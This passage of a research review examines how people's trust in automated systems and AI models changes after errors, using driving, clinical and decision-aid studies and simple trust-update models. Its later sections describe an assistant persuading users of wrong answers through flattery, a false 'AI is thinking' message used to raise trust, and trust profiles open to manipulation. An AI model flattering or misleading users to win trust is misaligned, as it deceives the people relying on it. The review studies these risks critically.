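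Later work found that this change was not universal. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) compared three groups over four weeks. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that some drivers became more distracted over time, while others were more distracted from the start whenever they used the system. The third group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used Pilot Assist, and this changed little between the first and second halves of the month. The software differed between groups, but Reagan said the researchers could not tell whether that caused the differences in behavior.

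A driver who is distracted from the first day may have high starting trust, and one who becomes distracted gradually may be learning from the car's good record. Both could also have got used to the car's attention reminders. In a separate IIHS study of 14 people new to partial automation, many quickly learned how long they could look away before a Tesla issued a reminder, which is different from learning how often the car makes mistakes.

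Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, measured trust, though in a simulator. Forty-five people completed five drives over 9 to 13 days and rated their trust before and after each one. Average trust rose slightly during most drives and fell slightly in the one or two days between them, especially early on. In the Beta model, trust changes only after a new success or failure, so the model can't explain a fall between drives. Forgetting could explain it, but a one-hour experiment is too short to show an effect that develops over days.

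The simulated car worked without interruption for 22 of these people and issued five takeover requests per drive to the other 23. The second group trusted it less overall, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that such requests calibrate trust. But that group had already reported significantly less trust before the first drive, and the change in trust over time did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers had also run the groups as separate studies, months apart, so the lower trust may have little to do with the requests.

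In the last drive of one study, the car failed to react to a construction barrier and gave no warning. Average trust fell, but the study ended after that drive, so it can't show whose trust would have recovered. Nkusi and colleagues knew of no published study that had used the Advanced Vehicle Technology dataset, a large record of real driving, mainly to investigate how drivers adapt to partial automation.

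### Clinicians and other users of AI

Studies of clinicians describe how trust forms but rarely track how it changes after errors. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* reports interviews from the pilot of a screening model at a Danish online clinic. Clinicians first tried to make sense of the model, then assessed the risk of using it, and then decided to rely on it under certain conditions. Displays of the model's uncertainty helped because the clinicians expected some cases to be ambiguous. Someone who expects ambiguity may see a wrong prediction as normal, but the study did not collect repeated ratings that could test this.

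*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies and found that self-reported trust, confidence or willingness to use AI increased in 28. Eleven documented positive changes in clinicians' behaviour, such as appropriate reliance or fewer overrides. These are counts of studies, so they don't show how many clinicians came to trust AI more or whether the same clinicians changed their behaviour.

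One person's trust can also rise in one respect and fall in another. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), people surveyed in three waves came to see AI as more reliable but became more cautious about how securely it handled their data. On a single trust scale, these two changes could cancel out.

### How small early differences can grow

Laboratory participants usually have to complete every trial, so they keep receiving evidence about the system even if they distrust it. At work, people can often stop using a system, and they may then miss the evidence that would have restored their trust. Two people who update in exactly the same way can therefore end up with permanently different levels of trust because one of them happened to see more errors early on.

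Suppose two people follow the Beta model with α = 1.5, β = 1 and weights of 1. Both start with a trust of 0.60, and both stop using an aid if their trust falls below 0.50. The first person sees an error on the first trial, so their trust drops to 0.43 and they stop using the aid. The second person sees a success first, which raises their trust to 0.71, and then an error, which lowers it to 0.56. This person continues using the aid, and if it is right 90% of the time, their trust will probably end up near 0.90.

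If the first person had continued and seen a success on the second trial, their trust would also have been 0.56. In the Beta model, the order of outcomes does not matter while people keep watching, but it matters a great deal when whether they watch depends on their trust. Someone who finds a permanently distrustful user a year later could easily conclude that the user is a disbeliever by temperament.

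Conversations with colleagues may also make people's trust in automation diverge. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee (2026) simulated teams whose members learned from their own experience with automation and from talking to each other. They distinguish convergent behaviour, in which people end up with similar trust wherever they start, from contingent behaviour, in which a small early disturbance can change how much trust they end up with.

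In the simulation, trust did not converge within or between teams. Renata and Lee report that this matches data from human participants, and they argue that studies lasting hours or days may have made convergence seem more general than it is. The simulation shows that divergence can arise from experience and conversation, but not how often real teams diverge over months, which would depend on how much people talk, whom they believe and whether they can stop using the automation.

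### Missing errors, ratings and users

Most field studies don't record which errors each person saw, so researchers can't distinguish a person who reacts strongly to errors from one who happened to see more of them. The university's invoice system cut the average processing time from 10.5 days to 2.3 across the whole organisation, but a clerk whose own invoices kept getting stuck may have had good reason to lose trust.

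Ratings taken months apart also miss most of what the laboratory studies measured. For someone with a constant learning rate of 0.3, an error initially leaves trust 30 points lower on a 100-point scale than a success would have. After ten more successes, the difference is less than one point. A clerk could process ten invoices in a morning, so a survey a month later would not detect the error's effect. An oscillator surveyed four times in a year might look like someone with a gradual trend, or like a steady person who marks the scale imprecisely.

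The people who lose the most trust may be the least likely to stay in a study. Suppose 100 people start with a trust score of 60. Eighty rise to 70, while the other 20 fall to 30 and stop answering. The study would then record an average of 70, although the average for all 100 people is 62.

Nearly half of the values in the invoice study's dataset were missing. The researchers found no significant differences between people with complete and incomplete data in age, sex, propensity to trust and several other characteristics. These checks can't detect whether someone stopped answering because their trust had fallen since their last answer. Employees did at least have to keep using the invoice system, even if they ignored the surveys.

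Surveys of voluntary users can miss people who have stopped using the automation. *Do driver's characteristics, system performance, perceived safety, and trust influence how drivers use partial automation?* (2023) surveyed extensive users of partly automated cars, who named lack of trust as one of their main reasons for switching the automation off. Drivers who had switched it off permanently would not have qualified as extensive users.

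The invoice researchers suggest exporting processing times and signs of mistakes from the system for each employee. With this log, researchers could compare how individuals react by adding just a one-question trust rating after errors and after a sample of successes. They would also need to keep questioning people who had stopped using the system, since those people's trust may never recover.

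## Calibrating reliance when users update differently

Suppose a system is right 75% of the time and has two users, one with a trust of 0.95 and the other with a trust of 0.55. Each user's trust is off by 20 points, but their average trust is 0.75, which matches the system's reliability exactly. A warning that lowered both users' trust by 10 points would halve the first user's error but raise the second's to 30 points. To assess calibration, a designer has to measure how far each person's trust is from the system's reliability, then average those distances.

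In this example and the calculations below, trust means a person's estimate of how often the system is right. Real trust ratings have a less precise meaning.

### One decision about reliance

Miscalibration affects accuracy only if it changes what someone does. For example, suppose a user is right 80% of the time alone and has a system that is right 90% of the time. The user relies on the system only when their trust exceeds 0.80. If they follow the Beta model and weigh each failure four times as heavily as a success, their trust settles at 0.69. They never rely on the system, so they are right 80% of the time instead of 90%. A user with a trust of 0.99 is also miscalibrated, but makes the same decisions as a user at 0.90 and is just as accurate.

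A user whose trust fluctuates can lose less accuracy than one whose trust is steadily low. If a user has a constant learning rate of 0.3, their trust averages 0.90 but drops below 0.80 after each error and usually takes two successes to return above that level. This user would rely on the system in about 79% of cases and be right in about 88%, provided they saw whether the system was right even when they ignored it. Their trust ratings would look erratic, but they would lose two points of accuracy, compared with ten for the user whose trust stays at 0.69.

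The threshold of 0.80 is also a belief about the user's own accuracy, and it can be wrong. A user who overestimates their own accuracy at 95% will refuse a system that they correctly believe to be right 90% of the time. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI. More information about the system would not help these users, who need feedback on their own accuracy.

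### How distrust locks in

People who stop using a system don't see its later successes, so experience corrects undertrust less often than overtrust. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023) reviews this asymmetry in many settings, from choosing restaurants to judging whether business partners are trustworthy, and explains why even a rational learner can develop the same bias.

Fast learners are especially likely to get stuck at low trust after an error. If a person with a learning rate of 0.3 starts with a trust of 0.90, one error lowers it to 0.63. They stop relying on the system, and if they get no feedback on advice they don't use, their trust stays at 0.63. With a learning rate of 0.05, one error would lower trust only to 0.86, and it would take three in a row to push it below 0.80. Over a long enough period, though, a slow learner will also see enough errors close together to stop relying on the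 system.

Distrust can have this effect even if it only reduces use. Denrell (2020), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, extends the argument to people who choose an option less often when they think badly of it. Someone who consults an aid on one case in ten instead of every case collects evidence about it a tenth as fast.

One possible remedy is to show people what would have happened if they had followed the advice. Fetchenhauer and Dunning (2010), in *Why So Cynical?*, tested this for trust in other people. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, but less so if they received feedback on everyone, including those they had declined to trust. Feedback only on the people they had trusted did not reduce the underestimate. Full feedback should also help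 people judge machines, but participants in Biswas and colleagues' first experiment saw the AI's answer on every trial and many still never changed their reports.

Users of AI assistants may get no feedback on whether an answer was correct. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with a language model that argued for answers the researchers had assigned to it. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they adopted a consistently accurate assistant's answer 67% of the time and a consistently wrong assistant's answer 21% of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable advantage for the accurate assistant.

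They also explain why such feedback is rare in practice. People mostly ask an AI about things they don't know, so they are badly placed to spot its errors. The results of financial or career advice arrive late and depend on much besides the advice, and some historical or political questions never get a definite answer. The differences between fast and slow learners hardly matter when neither has outcomes to learn from.

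### Three failures that need different remedies

Biswas and colleagues distinguish between a belief that doesn't change, a belief that changes too little, and a belief that changes while reliance stays the same. A belief can also change too much, as a fast learner's does after a single error.

If feedback doesn't change someone's belief about a system, more feedback of the same kind may not either. Biswas and colleagues suggest testing summaries of the system's whole record, other ways of presenting feedback, or prompts to reflect on it. A summary such as "Wrong in seven of the last ten grammar questions" might persuade someone who ignored each of the seven errors as it happened, but their data can't show whether it would. If the person had changed their mind without moving the slider, they hadn't failed to learn from the errors.

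The right way to correct a user's trust depends on whether it changes too little or too much after an error. Emphasising the latest error could help someone who under-reacts, but it would worsen the over-reaction of someone whose trust already falls by a third after each error. Showing the automation's full record is safer for both, because it gives the user who under-reacts a reason to keep revising their trust and lets the user who over-reacts see one error next to 90 successes.

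Jones and colleagues' first experiment comes close to showing people change their beliefs about an assistant without changing their behaviour enough. One group had four conversations with an assistant that was wrong every time, and saw the correct answer after each. In the fifth conversation the assistant argued against the participant's own answer, and 61% of participants switched to its side. Yet in a survey afterwards, they gave it 5.6 out of 7 for how often it said incorrect things. They had been unsure about the last question, so Jones and colleagues would have expected about 40% to switch by chance. Even so, people who knew the assistant's record made little use of that knowledge when the assistant argued with them.

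Gaps between trust and reliance seem to be common. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both trust and dependence, its term for reliance, and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. For people whose behaviour lags behind their beliefs, Biswas and colleagues recommend making it clearer what a belief implies for the decision at hand. For instance, a display could show the system's record on similar cases next to the user's own. A design team that collects only trust ratings would not notice this lag.

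### Learning each person's parameters

The most direct way to adapt a system is to fit a model to each user. Guo and Yang tried several schedules for collecting the ratings their Beta model needs. The table shows the number of ratings each schedule requires in a session of 100 trials, calculated from their description.

| Ratings during training | Ratings afterwards | Ratings the model uses | Average prediction error (RMSE) |
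|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 trials | Every 25th trial | 13 | 0.085 |
| First 5 | Every 10th | 14 | 0.076 |
| First 10 | Every 10th | 18 | 0.072 |
| First 10 | Every 5th | 27 | 0.064 |
| First 20 | Every 10th | 27 | 0.071 |
| First 40 | Every 10th | 45 | 0.068 |
| First 10 | Every 2nd | 54 | 0.059 |

Spreading ratings out seems to work better than collecting them all during a long training period at the start. Of the two schedules that use 27 ratings, the one with shorter training and more frequent ratings afterwards has the lower error. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the error covers only trials after training.

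Longer training helps with people who are hard to predict. When training increased from 5 to 10 trials, the average error fell only from 0.076 to 0.072, but its standard deviation across participants fell from 0.079 to 0.053. This suggests that five ratings were enough for most people but far too few for some.

An average error of 7 points may still be too large for a decision near the threshold. If the model predicts a trust of 0.85, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.07, the person's actual trust is below the 0.80 threshold about one time in four. A system that withheld an explanation based on that prediction would often withhold it from someone who was about to ignore good advice. The errors will also be largest for oscillators, whose trust crosses the threshold most often.

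Another approach learns from users' behaviour which kind of help works, without estimating their trust. Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built a tool called Modiste that doesn't require users to rate anything. It uses a contextual bandit, a method that tries different forms of support and gradually favours those that give better results for a given user and type of case. Srinivasan and Thomason, who worked on a rival method, object that Modiste assumes people respond to the same support in the same way over time, whereas support that misleads someone will change how they respond later. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, support this objection with exploratory evidence that people learned different strategies for using AI assistance depending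 on which kind they had seen before.

Adapting support can still improve decisions. *AI Recommendations*, an AlphaGalileo news release on research by Buçinca and Gajos, describes two experiments in which a system learned by trial and error when to offer which kind of help. People using a version designed for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people who always received the AI's answer.

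### One policy for each group

A designer with too little data for a personal model could prepare a few versions of the system and assign each user to one. *On Modeling Human Trust in Automation* took this approach, deriving separate policies for its followers and preservers. Each policy varied how much information the decision aid displayed, to calibrate trust and reduce workload. The fitted models predict that a single policy for everyone would calibrate trust less well, but the same models produced the groups, so the prediction needs a test with new users.

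Whether group policies are worthwhile depends on how often people end up in the wrong group and how much harm that does. Suppose the right policy raises a user's accuracy by 5 points, the wrong one lowers it by 10, and a general policy raises everyone's by 2. Group policies are then better than the general one only if the system assigns more than 80% of people correctly. In the earlier example of a car that asks for one trust rating, a low rating made it only 62% likely that the driver was sceptical, so the car should keep the general policy until it has more evidence.

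Wrong labels can also sustain themselves. If a system classifies someone as a disbeliever and shows them fewer recommendations, they will see less evidence that could change their mind, and their continued distrust will seem to confirm the label.

### Responding to moments of high or low trust

A system can also respond to a person's current trust without sorting users into types. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested this with laypeople answering two-option science questions and doctors choosing among four diagnoses. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated assistant's answer and its confidence, gave a final answer, learned which answer was correct, and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

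Trust at the start of a problem was closely related to how participants used the advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the assistant's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Across trust levels, the correlation between trust and how often people switched to the assistant's answer was between 0.80 and 0.95. This is compatible with the low correlation Patton and Wickens found across people, because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated the average behaviour at each trust level, which removes most of the variation between individuals.

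When trust was 4 or lower, the assistant added a short explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. The table shows the changes at those moments compared with groups that never received explanations. It counts only problems where the participant had first disagreed with the assistant. The ranges cover three settings: doctors, laypeople with a well-calibrated assistant, and laypeople with an overconfident one.

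| Moment | Explanation | Change in the targeted error | Change in final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Supports the answer | Under-reliance down 13–31% | Up 10–19% |
| High trust | Questions the answer | Over-reliance down 10–23% | Up 8–20% |

The timing of explanations mattered as well as their content. Giving supporting explanations on every problem helped less, and it made the doctors' decisions worse. In another test with a real language model and 60 laypeople, participants with low trust wrongly rejected 44% of correct answers when the assistant adapted to them and 65% when it didn't.

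These effects are large, but the explanations may not account for all of them. Participants who received a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before giving their final answer, and in another experiment, a ten-second pause with no explanation reduced over-reliance at moments of high trust. Also, if explanations restore some people's trust, those people no longer count as low-trust cases, so the people who remain may differ from the low-trust cases in the group without explanations. Accuracy also improved in almost all settings when the researchers counted every disagreement, though by less, which suggests that the benefit is real. The samples were small, with only 20 doctors in each condition.

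A fixed threshold can also misclassify people. A trust of 9 out of 10 is far too high for this assistant, whose calibrated version was right 71% of the time, but would be reasonable for one that was right 90% of the time. The doctors were right 74% of the time without help, so on average they had no reason to defer to the assistant. They could still have gained from relying on it selectively, which no single level of trust describes. A doctor who followed the assistant only when its displayed confidence was above 74%, and otherwise kept their own answer, would have been right about 79% of the time.

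The method also needs a trust rating after every problem. Srinivasan and Thomason tried estimating trust from the interaction instead, but none of their five estimates was good at detecting moments of high or low trust. The best correlated at 0.51 with people's real ratings on new data. Another, a version of prediction-error learning, correlated at 0.43. It applied the same learning rate to everyone, so a poor result is what one would expect if people update differently. Estimating a rate for each person might do better, but it would require collecting some of the ratings that the estimates were meant to replace.

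### Screening people before they start

A questionnaire is the least demanding option because people fill it in once. It is also the least informative about updating, since traits predict how much people trust a system better than they predict how that trust changes. Its results could reasonably serve as a starting estimate, to be replaced by one based on later behaviour.

People's behaviour during use looks like a more promising basis for calibrating reliance than their personality. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) found that a person's rate of over-reliance stayed stable throughout the study but was only marginally related to personality. The paper reports that over-reliers could not be reliably identified in advance, and it recommends adapting the assistance as people use it.

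Even a stable rate of over-reliance takes time to measure, because over-reliance shows only when the system is wrong. A system that is right 90% of the time gives about five wrong recommendations in 50 cases. If someone follows three of those five, their estimated over-reliance rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 15% to 95%. Measurement takes longer with a more accurate system because it makes fewer errors. A designer could speed this up by planting wrong recommendations in practice cases, at the risk of lowering trust in a system that rarely makes such mistakes.

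The more a method could harm a misclassified user, the stronger the evidence for the classification should be. Showing a few extra explanations to the wrong person wastes some of their time. Taking a decision away from a user, or hiding information they would have used, requires much stronger evidence than a questionnaire or ten trust ratings can provide.

### When reliability varies by task and by release

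All these methods become harder to use when the system's reliability varies by task. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on half of someone's tasks and 65% on the other half, while the person alone is right 80% of the time on both. The assistant is also right 80% of the time overall, so a person with one general level of trust in it would do no better by always relying on it than by never relying on it. If they relied on it only for the first kind of task, they would be right 87.5% of the time. But people may find it hard to trust the assistant differently for each kind of task, because their beliefs about it carry over from one task to the next.

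One possible solution is to tell users where a system is strong and weak, which *Beyond Predictions* (2025) studies. Another is for the system to decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) points out that users may react differently to this. Some may welcome a system that gives advice only when it is useful, while others may feel deprived of guidance they depend on. If the second group becomes less receptive to the advice it does get, some of the benefit of abstention is lost.

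A new release can make a well-founded belief about a system's accuracy out of date. Suppose three people have used a version that is right 70% of the time, and its replacement is right 95% of the time. Each person is right 80% of the time when working alone. Each sees every outcome and will rely on the new version once their trust in it exceeds 0.80.

| Person | Tasks before they rely on the new version, on average |
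|---|---|
| Constant learning rate of 0.3 | 2 |
| Constant learning rate of 0.05 | 10 |
| Beta model with equal weights, after 100 tasks with the old version | 67 |

The third person is slowest to notice the improvement because they learned the old version's reliability best. If they gave the old record a tenth of its weight when the new version arrived, they would need only seven tasks to notice it. A release notice with test results for each kind of task would give them a reason to discount the old record, and a display could start a fresh record for each version.

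Personal models go out of date for the same reason. A designer who keeps a user's fitted starting values after a major system update would be predicting trust in the old version. The user's relative sensitivity to successes and failures might carry over to the new version, but researchers would have to test that.

### Profiling users and raising their trust

Profiling users is most justified where treating them all the same serves some of them badly. The user who settles at 0.69 loses ten points of accuracy with a system that works well for everyone else, and a doctor who trusts an assistant too much may harm a patient. According to the news release on Buçinca and Gajos's work, laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-stakes systems on the assumption that a person will catch the errors, which is doubtful if nobody designs how the person and the system interact.

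Profiles of users' trust could be misused. A record of when someone stops questioning a machine would help a designer protect that person, but it would also help a company sell to them or mislead them, and an employer could use it to judge staff. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that an assistant is modelling their trust, and they reject using such models for manipulation. Yet in one of their own experiments, they tried to encourage people with low trust by showing a message for ten seconds that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no further reasoning. The message had little effect, but if it had worked, it would have raised trust by giving people a false impression of the system.

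A milder problem with tailored explanations is that two doctors with the same case would see different information because one trusts the assistant more, and neither could easily tell what the other had seen. Telling doctors that explanations are tailored helps, as would a button that shows the full set of arguments.

Raising trust is legitimate when trust is too low. Guo and Yang imagine a home robot that detects an unexpected drop in its owner's trust and tries to regain it. If the owner has overreacted to one mistake, this could restore a useful service. But if the robot has started to fail more often, the owner is right to trust it less, and the robot should be repaired or replaced. A robot designed to keep trust high would respond the same way in both cases. To calibrate trust instead, it would first have to compare the owner's trust with its own recent record.

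Designers may also raise trust in ways unrelated to reliability. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with successful persuasion. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), however, trust in an AI's competence was the only kind of trust significantly associated with reliance. Charm may therefore work better in some settings than in others, but where it works, it persuades people whether or not the advice is good.

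Complete trust could also weaken developers' reasons to make systems safe. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this as a repeated game in which trust means checking less often. A developer earns a benefit from each round in which a user adopts its product. Safe products cost more to make, and unsafe ones bring a penalty. If the benefit is 4, the extra cost of safety is 1, and the penalty is 0.5, a developer whose user never checks earns 3 per round from a safe product and 3.5 from an unsafe one. If the user checks every time and leaves after the first bad experience, an unsafe product earns 3.5 once, or 0.35 per round over ten rounds, while a safe one still earns 3 per round.

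Checking takes users some effort, so once most products are safe, people who never check do slightly better than people who do. If users then stop checking, unsafe products become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues found that safe and widely used systems emerge when the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety and checking is easy enough for users to do at least occasionally. When they simulated users who learn from their own experience, a mixture of user strategies was also important for keeping systems safe.

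The model is highly simplified, but it gives a reason not to treat every sceptical user as a problem. A disbeliever who checks a good system too often loses time or accuracy, but other users benefit from the errors the disbeliever finds. Making checks quicker and easier would reduce the disbeliever's losses without requiring anyone to change how much they trust the system.
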